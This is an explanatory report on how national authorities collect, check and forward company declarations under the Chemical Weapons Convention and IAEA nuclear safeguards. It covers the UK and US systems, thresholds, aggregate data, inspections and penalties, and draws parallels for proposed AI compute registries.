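# National authorities between companies and international inspectors: chemical and nuclear declarations, and what they offer compute registries

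## Why do companies report to their own government and not to the OPCW or the IAEA?

Two international systems rely on regular reports about what industry does with dangerous materials. The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC), in force since 1997, bans chemical weapons and requires declarations about the civilian chemical industry. Under nuclear safeguards, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in Vienna checks that states are not turning civilian nuclear material into weapons. A company that makes a declarable chemical or runs a reactor normally reports to an office of its own government, which then reports to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague or to the IAEA.

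In this two-layer design, the declarant is the company, university or other operator that owes a report. On the chemical side, the government office between the declarant and the international inspectors is called the national authority. The nuclear equivalent is the state system of accounting for and control of nuclear material (SSAC). For one group of European states, a regional body, Euratom, checks that operators comply.

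A compute registry is an official record of large AI data centers or chips, their owners and, in some proposals, their use. Private companies own much of this equipment, so the negotiators of an international agreement about it would have to decide whether owners should report to an international body directly or through their governments. The chemical and nuclear negotiators have already had to answer the same question.

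### What the two bodies look for

Many chemicals that could go into a weapon also go into ordinary products, so the CWC does not ban them outright. Article VI gives each state the right to make and use toxic chemicals for permitted purposes, and requires it to ensure that nobody under its jurisdiction uses them for anything else. The OPCW's staff, the Technical Secretariat, checks compliance by comparing what states declare with what inspectors find on site. The United States destroyed the last declared chemical weapons stockpile in July 2023, and the OPCW (2025) counted 229 inspections in 2024, 200 of them at industrial facilities.

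Nuclear safeguards cover a narrower set of materials. Under the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, every member without nuclear weapons must conclude a comprehensive safeguards agreement with the IAEA. Paragraph 28 of the IAEA's template for these agreements, INFCIRC/153, sets the aim of detecting in good time the diversion of "significant quantities" of nuclear material to weapons or unknown purposes, and of deterring it through the risk of early detection. A quantity is significant if, once it goes missing, nobody can rule out that the state has made a bomb. The IAEA article *Systems of Accounting for and Control of Nuclear Material*, from about 1975, put the amount needed for an explosive device at up to 8 kilograms of plutonium or 25 kilograms of uranium-235.

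In 1992 the IAEA's Board of Governors affirmed that inspectors must verify that a state's declarations are complete as well as correct, according to the agency's *Guidance for States Implementing Comprehensive Safeguards Agreements and Additional Protocols* (2016). In 1997 the Board approved the model for the Additional Protocol, an agreement that gives the IAEA more information and wider access. The five nuclear-weapon states in the Non-Proliferation Treaty have no obligation to accept safeguards, though all five have volunteered to accept some.

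The CWC sorts the chemicals of most concern into three lists, called schedules. Schedule 1 includes nerve and blister agents, which have very few peaceful uses. Schedules 2 and 3 carry lighter controls, and industry often makes Schedule 3 chemicals in bulk. The treaty also covers plants that make unlisted organic chemicals above a set quantity, known as other chemical production facilities (OCPFs). The Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act* (2026), which covers the United Kingdom, gives that quantity as 200 tonnes a year, or 30 tonnes if the chemicals contain phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine.

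A declaration threshold is the quantity above which a site must submit its own declaration and may receive inspectors. A site below it has to report less, or nothing. The typical declarant is a fairly ordinary chemical plant. In 2025 one British organisation declared Schedule 1 activity, nine declared Schedule 2, none declared Schedule 3, and 66 declared unlisted organic chemicals. Another 253 submissions covered smaller quantities that go only into national totals. Worldwide, plants that make unlisted organic chemicals, known as other chemical production facilities (OCPFs), received 137 of the 200 industry inspections that the OPCW carried out in 2024.

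### Only a state can compel a company

A treaty creates duties for the states that join it. Article VI of the CWC requires each state to make an initial declaration within 30 days of the treaty taking effect for it, to make further declarations every year, and to let inspectors into facilities. Neither Article VI nor Article VII, which covers national measures, places a duty directly on companies. Because a chemical manufacturer is not a party to the treaty, it could ignore an OPCW request for its production figures, and the OPCW would have no court in which to fine it.

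Article VII of the Chemical Weapons Convention requires each member state to use national law to prohibit people and companies under its jurisdiction from doing anything the treaty forbids the state itself to do. The state must back this prohibition with criminal penalties that also apply to its nationals abroad. Under paragraph 4, it must name a national authority, either an existing office or a new one, as its point of contact for the OPCW and the other members.

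In Britain, for example, the Chemical Weapons Act 1996 obliges companies, universities and individuals who work with certain toxic chemicals to give the government the information it requests. The Department for Energy Security and Net Zero explains that the Act also obliges them to admit OPCW inspectors who come to verify that information. Their duty to admit international inspectors therefore comes from British law.

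The design therefore depends on each state having passed such a law. According to the OPCW's *Overview of the Status of Implementation of Article VII* (2025), 192 of the 193 member states had a national authority at the end of July 2025, with Somalia the exception. Only 166 had reported any implementing legislation, so at least 26 states had a national authority but no reported law. Of those 166, 130 had legislation covering everything in the OPCW's minimum set, which includes criminal penalties and reporting on trade in scheduled chemicals.

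Even fewer states, 118, have a full declaration regime for OCPFs. That figure is hard to interpret because some states without declarable plants have adopted industrial rules anyway, some states with such plants have not yet reported any, and all of the data comes from the states themselves.

### One answerable counterpart

INFCIRC/153, the template for nuclear safeguards agreements, describes the national layer in more detail than the CWC does. A committee settled its contents in 1970. The IAEA wrote a few years later that the basic idea was for a national organisation in each state to lay the foundations for international safeguards as far as possible. Paragraph 7 therefore requires each state to establish and maintain a system of accounting for and control of its nuclear material (SSAC), including the responsible authority, the operating and accounting records, the computer systems and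 the reporting procedures. Paragraph 32 specifies some of the parts, such as a measurement system and procedures for taking a physical inventory. Article VII of the CWC has no comparable list.

The international body benefits from having one counterpart in each state. A state may delegate the accounting work, in some cases to the companies themselves, but it remains responsible to the IAEA. If a figure looks wrong, the agency knows whom to ask, and the government cannot tell it to settle the matter with a contractor. The arrangement also saves effort, because paragraph 31 of INFCIRC/153 (in the copy hosted by the Federation of American Scientists) requires the IAEA to make full use of the national system and avoid duplicating its work unnecessarily. INFCIRC/153 also gives companies some protection by limiting the IAEA to the minimum information it needs and requiring it to protect commercial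 secrets.

The weakness in this arrangement is that national systems and international safeguards guard against different threats. Experts whom the IAEA convened in Tokyo in November 1973 concluded that a national system is directed against diversion by "operators, individuals or groups" within the state's jurisdiction. International safeguards exist largely because the state itself might divert material, and a government that wanted a weapon would control the office that compiles the evidence. Paragraph 7 partly addresses this by requiring the IAEA to verify the national system's findings and to make independent measurements and observations in doing so. According to the IAEA article, the agency alone is responsible for detecting diversion and cannot transfer that responsibility.

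It is harder to decide how much a good national system should reduce the IAEA's own work. The same article distinguished two levels of national checking. At "level I", the government checks that operators are able to account for their material. At "level II", it continuously verifies that their accounting has been effective, which is close to what the IAEA does. If a state achieved level II, the IAEA could verify inventories less often and would need to be able to detect only larger quantities of material. If the state's performance declined, the IAEA could increase its own effort again. According to the article, nobody had quantified how much stricter national checks improved the IAEA's conclusions. By 2016, the IAEA was treating the national system's technical capability as one of several factors in planning its work for each state, which still leaves much to judgement.

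### What the office in the middle does

A national authority has six tasks: finding who must declare, collecting their data, checking it, combining it, sending the result to the international agency, and escorting inspectors. An authority can do some of these well and others poorly, and each has a different legal basis.

A national authority first has to find the organisations that must declare, because no government starts with a full list of them. According to the reasons attached to India's implementing bill, reproduced by Indian Kanoon, data would have to be gathered continuously and on time from industrial units "scattered all over the country". The British authority deals with about 350 organisations a year. The authority then needs legal power to collect the information. The OPCW's *Model Decree on the Establishment of a National Authority* (2008), a template for governments to adapt,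 would let the authority require any person or company to provide relevant information. It would also require the authority to keep a national registry of regulated chemical activities and compile the state's declarations from it. This registry is probably the closest equivalent in the chemical system to a compute registry.

A state that forwarded its companies' chemical declarations to the OPCW unread would not obviously be breaching a specific rule. The OPCW's *National Implementation Framework* (2019) lists submitting annual declarations as a treaty obligation, but it lists looking for discrepancies in company data before submission, and comparing the data with other sources, only as best practices. The IAEA puts more weight on checking. Under its guidance, the national or regional authority must evaluate whether operators' information is correct and complete before sending it on, although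 the guidance has no legal force.

The national authority combines company figures into a national declaration, which gives some data by named site and some only as yearly totals. It then transmits the declaration to the international body in the agreed form and by the treaty deadline. It also escorts inspectors at the plant. Under the model decree, its staff accompany the OPCW team and help to provide the documents that inspectors are entitled to see. The United Kingdom received five routine inspections in 2025, three at sites that make unlisted organic chemicals.

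### Which office gets the job

The OPCW lets each state decide the size, structure and mandate of its national authority, and governments have given the job to very different offices. A country with little declarable industry may have only one or two people inside an existing ministry, while one with a large industry may set up a standalone agency. By 2008, when the OPCW drew up its model decree, most states had chosen an inter-ministerial body, usually chaired by the foreign ministry. Oman still works this way, and its Foreign Ministry's *National Authority on the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons meets* (2026) records a May 2026 meeting led by the head of the ministry's global affairs department.

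The British authority is in the energy department. As of 2008, Spain's authority had its secretariat in the government's industry and energy office, Panama's authority was in the health ministry, and Bolivia's was in the defence ministry. In Portugal, a scientific research institute supported the foreign ministry.

The United States divides the work among several agencies. For chemicals, *22 USC 6711* (OpenJurist's copy) has the President designate the State Department as the national authority, which must coordinate with an interagency group. The Commerce Department collects the declarations from industry. For nuclear material, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) sets the accounting rules, and an older NRC document matches the agency's regulations to the elements that paragraph 32 of INFCIRC/153 requires.

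France went further in splitting the chemical work among ministers. In the arrangement the OPCW described in 2008, the foreign minister was the national authority and sent the declarations to The Hague, so the OPCW still had a single counterpart. The industry minister compiled the declarations for civilian plants, and the defence minister compiled them for military sites and arranged escorts there. The interior minister handled old chemical munitions, and the customs minister handled imports and exports.

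Splitting the work this way lets each ministry deal with the sites it already knows, but the ministries then have to coordinate. The OPCW reported in 2025 that some states had no full overview of their own laws on the Convention. It named weak national coordination as a crucial factor, since other ministries may not tell the national authority when the rules change.

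## How do company figures become a national chemical declaration?

For most scheduled chemicals, a national authority forecasts each year's activity before the year begins and reports the actual activity after it ends. It sends the OPCW plant-site declarations, which describe individual factories by name, and aggregate national data, which gives the country's totals for each chemical. The fullest account of the rules is the OPCW's *Declarations Handbook 2013* (2022), a non-binding guide to the treaty and to its members' later decisions.

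### The reporting year

A state must declare past activities within 90 days after the calendar year ends. It must declare planned Schedule 1 activity at least 90 days before the year begins, and planned Schedule 2 and 3 activity at least 60 days before. It doesn't have to forecast activity at OCPFs, and only has to update its list of them within 90 days after the year ends. The Department for Energy Security and Net Zero publishes Britain's filing dates, and Britain met every deadline in 2025.

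| What Britain declared | Deadline | Date filed |
|---|---|---|
| Past activities in 2024 | 31 March 2025 | 18 March 2025 |
| Planned Schedule 1 activity in 2026 | 3 October 2025 | 20 August 2025 |
| Planned Schedule 2 and 3 activity in 2026 | 2 November 2025 | 23 September 2025 |

Companies have to report before the national declaration is due, because the authority needs time to compile their figures. In Britain the authority serves each organisation with a legal notice that sets a deadline. According to the UK government's *Chemical Weapons Convention guidance notes* (2013), an organisation commits an offence if it misses the deadline without a reasonable excuse or knowingly gives false or misleading information. Someone with legal authority to sign for the organisation must approve the form, even if there was no activity to declare.

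Forecasts are harder to get right than records. In its guidance for Schedule 2 sites, the UK government (2025) accepts that describing the coming year may be "an extremely difficult task for companies". The treaty therefore lets states add to a forecast up to five days before the new activity starts. A state must do this if, for example, a Schedule 2 plant takes on another chemical, raises its planned quantity or works outside the period it gave. It does not have to correct the forecast if the plant produces less than planned. The OPCW relies on these updates to plan inspections, although many arrive late.

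### Declarations about a named site

A plant site is roughly a factory, with one or more plants under one operator's control and shared offices, laboratories and stores. Whether it needs its own declaration depends on the chemical, its quantity and what the site does with it. The CWC distinguishes production (making the chemical through a reaction), processing (a physical step such as purifying or blending it) and consumption (turning it into another chemical).

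All three activities count for Schedule 2. The threshold is 1 tonne for the precursors in part B of the schedule, 100 kilograms for two of the toxic chemicals in part A, and 1 kilogram for the third, BZ. A site must declare if it exceeded the threshold in any of the previous three calendar years or expects to do so in the next one, so a plant cannot avoid declaring by pausing for a year. Routine inspections start at ten times these quantities. For Schedule 3, only production counts, and the threshold is 30 tonnes in the previous or the coming year. A site that only imports or exports scheduled chemicals does not need its own declaration.

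States declare less detail about chemicals that are assumed to pose less risk. For a Schedule 2 site, the state gives the operator, the address, the production capacity of each plant and the quantities the site produced, processed, consumed, imported and exported, all to three significant figures. It also names the countries the site exported to directly. For domestic sales, it indicates only whether the chemical went to another industrial company, a trader or some other destination. Schedule 3 sites report their production as a range.

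OCPFs report even less. Each site gives its total output of unlisted organic chemicals in one of three bands: 200 to 1,000 tonnes, 1,000 to 10,000 tonnes, or more than 10,000 tonnes. It also reports broad product groups and the number of plants, but not the names of the chemicals. The OPCW acknowledges that, with so little information, it usually discovers only during an inspection that a site should not have been declared. One common mistake is to declare a factory that only mixes bought-in ingredients into pesticides or medicines, with no chemical reaction.

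If a state sends individual updates to its list of OCPFs and submits nothing about a site already on it, the OPCW assumes that nothing has changed and keeps the site there. The OPCW therefore encourages states to replace the whole list every year, which reduces the risk of sending inspectors to a plant that has closed.

### Totals for the whole country

Aggregate national data covers only Schedules 2 and 3. For each Schedule 2 chemical, the state fills in one form with five national totals: produced, processed, consumed, imported and exported. For each Schedule 3 chemical, it reports only the totals produced, imported and exported, because the treaty does not require figures for processing or consumption. A second form breaks down imports and exports by partner country. Neither form requires company names or details of individual shipments.

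The treaty requires these totals but does not explain how to calculate them. When members adopted the OPCW's *Reporting of Aggregate National Data for Schedule 2 and 3 Chemicals* (1997) in December 1997, they still listed questions that needed further work, including how to aggregate production data. The Conference of the States Parties, the meeting of all the treaty's members, settled several of these questions in October 2002.

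Its decision on aggregate data has four main requirements:

- National import and export figures must include everyone who moves a declarable chemical across the border, including traders who never operate a plant.
- A Schedule 2 total must appear if the whole country's figure for that activity exceeds the chemical's threshold. The thresholds are the same quantities that apply to plant sites.
- For Schedule 3, imports and exports must appear if the national total exceeds 30 tonnes.
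- Once a state reports an import or export total, it must also list every partner country. If trade with one partner is below the threshold, the state may write "less than" the threshold instead of the exact amount.

The Conference introduced the thresholds so that a laboratory importing a few grams for research would not by itself oblige its government to file a declaration. It asked states to apply the decision before January 2004.

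The decision lets each state choose how to collect the figures. A government may ask companies directly, use customs records or add up import and export licences, and these sources can give different totals. Licences, for example, tend to overstate trade because companies ask for more than they expect to ship. The Conference failed to agree on how to report national production of Schedule 3 chemicals, and asked the Executive Council, a smaller body of member states, to keep working on it. As of January 2022 there was still no agreed guideline.

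Members also had no common understanding of what counted as an import until they adopted the OPCW's *Guidelines Regarding Declaration of Import and Export Data* (2008). Under these guidelines, an import is a physical movement of the chemical into the country, and the importing state names the country that dispatched it. If a British trader orders German-made stock from a Swiss firm, which has it sent from a Dutch warehouse, Britain should declare an import from the Netherlands. The guidelines are voluntary, so another state in Britain's position could still name Germany.

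Britain collects data on every quantity of Schedule 2 and 3 chemicals, however small. The UK government told companies that this followed from the 2002 decision, and a newer edition of its guidance, *Aggregate National Data Electronic Declarations for Schedule 2 and 3 chemicals*, still cites a Conference decision as the origin of the requirement. The 2002 decision does not require any particular method of collection, but it is hard to know whether a national total has passed 1 tonne without counting the small amounts.

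### A worked example

In a hypothetical country, four companies handle the same Schedule 2 chemical, a precursor with a 1-tonne threshold. In one year, plant A makes 40 tonnes, plant B processes 0.6 tonnes, trader C imports 5 tonnes and trader D exports 0.4 tonnes. All four handle the chemical in pure form, and none handled more in earlier years or plans to handle more the next year.

Only plant A needs its own declaration, because plant B is below the threshold and the traders do not operate plants. The OPCW learns plant A's name, its location and its output of 40.0 tonnes, which is also enough to make it eligible for routine inspection.

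The national form then shows 40.0 tonnes produced and 5.00 tonnes imported. The OPCW instructs states to leave a field blank if the national total is below the threshold, so the 0.6 tonnes processed and the 0.4 tonnes exported do not appear. The country form shows where trader C's 5 tonnes came from. If 4.5 tonnes came from one country and 0.5 from another, the state enters 4.50 for the first and "<1" for the second, or the exact figure if it prefers.

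For these four companies, a state that counts every quantity and follows the OPCW's instructions files the same form as a state that asks only companies above 1 tonne to report. The forms differ when small quantities add up. Suppose plant E processes another 0.7 tonnes and trader F exports another 0.8. National processing is now 1.3 tonnes and national exports are 1.2 tonnes, both above the threshold, even though no single company involved in either activity has reached it.

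| National total (tonnes) | Companies A to D, either method | Companies A to F, every quantity counted | Companies A to F, only those above 1 tonne counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Produced | 40.0 | 40.0 | 40.0 |
| Processed | blank | 1.30 | blank |
| Consumed | blank | blank | blank |
| Imported | 5.00 | 5.00 | 5.00 |
| Exported | blank | 1.20 | blank |

The state that collects data only from companies above a threshold has left out two totals that the 2002 decision requires. It was free to choose how to collect the data, but the threshold for reporting to the OPCW applies to the country as a whole. A total that the state does report can also look complete but be too low. If five more traders each imported 0.9 tonnes, true imports would be 9.5 tonnes, but the state would still report 5.00. A compute registry that took reports only from large chip owners would produce the same kind of undercount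 if it were used to estimate a country's total stock.

Counting everything risks counting the same goods twice. If plant B bought its 0.6 tonnes from trader C and both reported an import, the national total would rise to 5.6 tonnes. British rules prevent this by asking only the direct importer to declare, so the trader reports the import and a company that buys from a trader inside the country does not.

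When a chemical is part of a mixture, states declare only the weight of the chemical itself, and they may ignore weak mixtures. The cut-off is a concentration of 30% for the precursors in part B of Schedule 2 and for all Schedule 3 chemicals. If trader C had imported 5 tonnes of a 40% mixture, the state would count 2 tonnes. If the mixture had been 25%, the state would count nothing, although the shipment would contain 1.25 tonnes of the chemical. For the toxic chemicals in part A of Schedule 2, the cut-off is only 1%, with a limited exemption for small amounts of mixtures up to 10%.

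### How much of British reporting reaches the OPCW by name

In Britain, far more organisations contribute data to the national totals than file their own declarations. The Department for Energy Security and Net Zero has figures for both groups for every year since 2004. Each year's declarations cover activity in the previous year. An organisation may appear in more than one category, so adding up the figures does not give the number of companies.

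| Year of declaration | Schedule 1 | Schedule 2 | Schedule 3 | Unlisted organic chemicals | Aggregate data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1998 | 2 | 9 | 14 | 153 | not collected in this form |
| 2004 | 2 | 11 | 12 | 142 | 281 |
| 2015 | 1 | 18 | 6 | 91 | 287 |
| 2025 | 1 | 9 | 0 | 66 | 253 |

Since 2004, the number of British declarations about named sites has fallen from 167 to 76, mainly because far fewer sites declare unlisted organic chemicals. The number of organisations contributing to the aggregate data has fallen by only a tenth, so those data now make up a larger part of what the OPCW receives from Britain. They were its only regular source on Schedule 3 chemicals in Britain in 2025, because no British site produced enough of any of them to file its own declaration.

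Supplying figures for the aggregate data does not in itself expose a company to inspection, according to UK government guidance. This probably makes it easier to ask companies to report small quantities. But it also means that the OPCW's routine inspectors will not normally visit most of the organisations behind the British totals, so the accuracy of those totals depends largely on the British authority.

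### What the OPCW can check from totals

Trade figures are the easiest to check because two states report the same shipment. The Technical Secretariat compares each state's declared exports with its partners' declared imports. If the difference is larger than the chemical's threshold, the Secretariat treats it as a transfer discrepancy and writes to both states.

Suppose traders D and F in the example both sell to the same country, which correctly declares an import of 1.20 tonnes. If the exporting state counted only companies above 1 tonne, it would declare no exports. The difference is more than 1 tonne, so the OPCW would notice it. If trader D's 0.4 tonnes were the only shipment, the OPCW would ignore the difference. The check also fails if both governments miss the same trade.

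Only the state itself reports its national production, but the OPCW can compare that figure with the site declarations. In the example, plant A's 40 tonnes account for the whole national total. If the state had declared 60 tonnes, the other 20 would have to come from at least twenty plants making no more than a tonne each, or from a larger plant that should have declared and did not. The second explanation would be much more likely. The comparison works only if the two sets of figures stay consistent. The OPCW asks states that correct a Schedule 2 or 3 site's past declaration to consider whether the national total needs correcting too.

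The national form has no line for stocks, so the OPCW cannot subtract what went out from what came in and check whether anything is missing. In the example, the country gained 45 tonnes of the chemical and declared no consumption. Plant A's declaration would give some idea of where its output went, but the OPCW would know nothing about what happened to trader C's 5 tonnes after they crossed the border.

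The gap is wider for Schedule 3. A company could buy 500 tonnes of a Schedule 3 chemical from a domestic producer and use all of it without appearing in either kind of declaration, because neither covers consumption. The OPCW would see the producer and the quantity made nationally, but not the buyer.

National totals conceal a company's business only if several companies produce or trade the same chemical. In the example, the national production figure is plant A's output, and the import figure is trader C's annual purchases, broken down by country. Anyone who knew that trader C was the only importer could learn from the national form how much it bought and from which countries. The OPCW itself claims only that aggregate trade data does "not necessarily" disclose confidential business information.

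## How does the US Commerce Department collect chemical declarations?

American companies send their chemical declarations to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), a Commerce Department office that also runs US export controls, including those on AI chips. BIS checks and compiles the figures, then passes them to the State Department, which sends them to the OPCW. The Chemical Weapons Convention Regulations (CWCR), 15 CFR parts 710 to 729, set out what companies must do.

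### From the treaty to the company

The United States ratified the CWC on 25 April 1997, four days before the treaty took effect, but no US law yet required companies to report. The Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act, enacted on 21 October 1998, allows the government to require declarations from private companies and to give OPCW inspectors access to their sites, as the Bureau of Industry and Security (2006) explained when it issued its final rules. Executive Order 13128, which President Clinton signed on 25 June 1999, made the State Department the national authority and gave the Commerce Department the power to write regulations and obtain warrants.

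BIS published the CWCR as an interim rule on 30 December 1999, more than two years after the treaty's May 1997 deadline for the first US declaration. Private makers of Schedule 1 chemicals filed their initial declarations with BIS in February 2000, almost three years after the treaty took effect.

As of June 2026, the Secretary of State directs the national authority, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *General Information and Overview of the Chemical Weapons Convention Regulations (CWCR)*. The Secretary coordinates with the Secretaries of Commerce, Defense and Energy, the Attorney General, and the heads of any other agencies the President adds.

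The CWCR apply throughout the United States except at certain federal facilities. Defense and Energy Department facilities are exempt, even if contractors run them. Other federal agencies can opt out by notifying the national authority. A private company that leases a federal building and decides for itself how to use it is still covered.

The excluded facilities remain subject to the treaty, and the State Department forwards declarations from the Defense Department and other agencies along with those from Commerce. This matters most for Schedule 1 chemicals. In 2006, the only two US facilities allowed to make them for protective purposes, such as testing defensive equipment, belonged to the Defense Department.

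BIS could not build the system on reports that companies already filed. According to its *Supporting Statement for Chemical Weapons Convention Declaration and Report Handbook and Forms* (2025), which justifies the forms to the White House budget office, environmental rules left out some of the relevant chemicals, applied only to manufacturers, and allowed more time for reporting than the treaty does.

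### What companies must file

BIS sets out the duties for each class of chemical in a separate part of the CWCR: *Activities Involving Schedule 1 Chemicals*, *Activities Involving Schedule 2 Chemicals*, *Activities Involving Schedule 3 Chemicals* and *Activities Involving Unscheduled Discrete Organic Chemicals (UDOCs)*. The last covers the plants that the OPCW calls OCPFs. The table shows the rules as they stood between April and August 2026.

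| Class | A site must declare if | Routine inspections are possible if | Main forms for past activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | it makes more than 100 grams in total | it has to declare | 1-1, 1-2, 1-2A, 1-2B |
| Schedule 2 | one plant makes, processes or consumes more than 1 kg of BZ, 100 kg of PFIB or Amiton, or 1 tonne of a part B precursor | one plant exceeds ten times that quantity | 2-1, 2-2, 2-3, 2-3A |
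| Schedule 3 | one plant makes more than 30 tonnes of a single chemical | its declared plants together make more than 200 tonnes of the chemical | 3-1, 3-2, 3-3 |
| Unlisted organic chemicals | it makes more than 200 tonnes in total, or one plant makes more than 30 tonnes of a single chemical containing phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine | it makes more than 200 tonnes in total | a two-page form |

Every filing needs a certification. Under the Schedule 2 rules, each plant and each activity counts separately. A plant that made 800 kilograms of thiodiglycol, a part B precursor, and consumed 300 kilograms of it would not have to declare, because neither activity passed the 1-tonne threshold.

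Companies must send BIS data on the past year by 28 February, which leaves BIS and the State Department about a month to meet the treaty deadline. Forecasts for Schedules 1 and 2 are due by 3 September of the year before, 30 days ahead of the treaty deadline for Schedule 1 and 60 days ahead for Schedule 2. Schedule 1 forecasts were due by 3 August until BIS gave companies another month in a 2006 rule change.

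Companies must also tell BIS when their plans change. For example, a Schedule 2 site must file at least 15 days before it starts using an additional chemical or raises its planned quantity by 20% or more. That leaves BIS ten days to pass on the change before the treaty's deadline.

Schedule 1 chemicals have extra rules. A company that wants to start making more than 100 grams a year must file an initial declaration 200 days in advance. Companies must also give 45 days' notice before importing or exporting any quantity, so that the United States can give the OPCW the 30 days' notice that the treaty requires. Small medical shipments of saxitoxin, a toxin with diagnostic uses, need only three days' notice to BIS. According to the supporting statement, no private American site currently makes enough Schedule 1 chemicals to require a declaration.

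An OCPF with nothing new to declare can send a one-page "No Changes" form. One whose output has fallen to 200 tonnes or less can send a "Change in Inspection Status" form in December. Without this second form, the OPCW could still inspect the site in the first three months of the next year, because the new US declaration would not have arrived yet. The regulation sets the deadline at 15 December, but BIS's *Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC)* web page gives 14 December for the 2026 forms.

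These duties have changed little in recent years. As of April 2026, the latest amendment marked in the Schedule 2 rules dates from July 2023, and BIS reported no program changes in its 2025 statement.

### Declarations and reports

The CWCR distinguish between a "declaration" and a "report". A declaration covers activity at a site that has passed a threshold for making, processing or consuming chemicals, and the United States sends the site's data to the OPCW. A report covers only imports and exports. BIS adds the reported figures to the national totals, and the OPCW does not learn which company supplied them.

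A trading company that only imports and exports Schedule 2 or 3 chemicals therefore files reports, and routine inspectors do not visit it. A single factory may have to file both a declaration and a report. If it makes and exports a Schedule 2 chemical, it includes the exports in its declaration, but it files a report for exports of a different Schedule 2 chemical that it does not have to declare. Imports and exports of Schedule 3 chemicals always count as reported data, even when a declared site enters them on the same form as its production.

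Schedule 1 chemicals are the exception, because the United States sends the OPCW details of every import and export of them, including those by companies that do not have to declare a site.

A company has to report its trade in Schedule 2 and 3 chemicals only if its own trade exceeds the threshold, which is 30 tonnes for Schedule 3 and the quantity given in the table for Schedule 2. (One example in the Schedule 2 rules gives the threshold for Amiton as 1 kilogram, but the rule itself sets it at 100 kilograms.) This method produced the undercount in the worked example above, so the US totals will miss small traders' shipments unless BIS finds them in another way.

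The gap could be large, judging by the number of filings. Britain, which collects data on every quantity, had 253 contributors to its totals in 2025. BIS counted only 150 filings on Schedules 2 and 3 in its 2025 statement, although the American chemical industry is much larger. Those 150 include site declarations, and some companies file more than once, so fewer than 150 companies filed.

BIS does not keep smaller figures that companies send voluntarily. If a filing was not required, BIS returns it with a letter of explanation and keeps only the letter. This protects confidential business information but leaves the national totals less complete than they could be.

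### Following one plant through the system

Suppose a factory in Ohio makes 12 tonnes of thiodiglycol in 2026. It consumes 0.6 tonnes to make dyes and exports 3 tonnes to Germany. It also imports 2 tonnes of dimethyl methylphosphonate, another part B precursor, from Japan and resells it without processing it. It did much the same in 2024 and 2025.

The factory first checks each activity against the 1-tonne threshold. It must declare because its production of thiodiglycol is above the threshold, but it leaves the consumption field blank because its consumption is below it. The factory includes its exports in the declaration because they involve the chemical it makes. It lists its imports from Japan in a report instead, because they involve a chemical it does not have to declare.

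By 28 February 2027 the factory sends BIS a certification signed by a responsible official, the four Schedule 2 forms, and a trade form for each of the two chemicals. It can file on paper or through BIS's web system. It rounds quantities to the nearest 10 kilograms and lists imports and exports by country. Its forecast for 2027 is due earlier, by 3 September 2026.

BIS reviews the forms for completeness and accuracy. It then compiles the national declaration and gives it to the State Department, which must get it to The Hague by 31 March. The OPCW learns the factory's name, its 12 tonnes of production and its 3 tonnes of exports to Germany. The 2 tonnes it imported from Japan appear only in the US import total for dimethyl methylphosphonate, and the 0.6 tonnes it consumed do not appear at all.

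Because the factory made more than 10 tonnes, OPCW inspectors may visit it. If it stopped making thiodiglycol at the end of 2026, it would still have to file declarations for 2027 and 2028, because the requirement is based on three years of production. It would enter "0" for production in both declarations. It would also have to enter "0" if it had made 900 kilograms, because a zero in this field means only that production did not exceed the threshold.

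### When the OPCW sends inspectors

BIS leads and escorts all inspections of sites under the CWCR. BIS's *Initial and Routine Inspections of Declared Facilities* describes the procedure as of April 2026. The OPCW notifies the State Department at least 48 hours before its inspectors reach a Schedule 2 site, or at least 120 hours before for a Schedule 3 site or an OCPF. The State Department then has to send written notice to the owner and the operator within six hours, or as soon as possible after that. BIS separately asks the site's designated inspection contact whether the site consents to the inspection.

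If the site has not consented within four hours, BIS seeks an administrative warrant. For a Schedule 2 site, the two steps could leave BIS 38 of the 48 hours to get the warrant before the inspectors arrive. The site is entitled to withhold consent even if the United States and the OPCW have already agreed on inspection procedures for it.

A site can ask BIS to send an advance team, free of charge, to help it prepare. When the inspectors arrive, plant staff brief them for up to three hours. The inspectors can then examine the declared plant, see the records behind the declaration, interview staff, take photographs and, under certain conditions, take samples. The inspection itself can last up to 96 hours at a Schedule 2 site and 24 hours at a Schedule 3 site or an OCPF, unless the inspectors and US officials agree to extend it. Each site in these classes can receive at most two inspections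 a year, and the United States can receive at most 20 a year at Schedule 3 sites and OCPFs combined.

The US officials who accompany the inspectors are called the host team. Plant employees help in practice but are not members, because only federal officials can obtain warrants or negotiate for the United States. The team leader, from the Commerce Department, decides whether a request to see a building or a record is reasonable, and gives the official US comments on the inspectors' preliminary findings. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has already reviewed the declaration the inspectors have come to check, and its officials also help decide how much the inspectors see.

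A facility agreement sets the inspection procedures for one site. The US government concludes it with the OPCW, and the site can comment on the draft. Schedule 1 facilities must have an agreement. Schedule 2 facilities need one unless they and the OPCW agree to do without it, and facilities in the other classes get one only if they ask for one. By 2025, only two American facilities had one.

After the visit, BIS sends the site the final inspection report and gives it at least seven working days to comment. It then writes to the site about anything that needs correcting. If the declaration was wrong, the site has 45 days to amend it after receiving this letter.

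### Records and penalties

Companies must keep the records behind each filing for five years, either at the site or where site staff can access them electronically, according to BIS. A company that sells a plant but keeps the old records must still make them available for an inspection.

As of April 2026, BIS's *Enforcement* rules penalise wilful violations. Refusing or obstructing an authorised inspection carries a civil penalty of up to $25,000, and each day counts as a separate violation. Failing to file, keep records or give access to them carries a civil penalty of up to $5,000. Either kind of violation can also be a crime, punishable by a fine, up to a year in prison, or both. The Commerce Department adjusts the civil maximums for inflation, so the amounts in force are higher than those in the text of the rules.

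The American rules are more lenient than the British ones because they require wilfulness. In Britain, a company commits an offence if it misses a deadline without a reasonable excuse, whereas an American company that forgot to file would probably not face a penalty under the CWCR. The list of violations has no separate entry for false figures, but other federal law makes it a crime to lie to the government.

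BIS investigates suspected violations and prepares the charges, but the Secretary of State formally opens a civil case. The company then has 15 business days to request a hearing before an administrative law judge. The Justice Department and the courts handle unlawful imports of scheduled chemicals instead, because the import restrictions rest on the government's emergency economic powers. The CWCR still list the maximum civil penalty for these imports as $50,000, a figure from 1996 that Congress has since raised.

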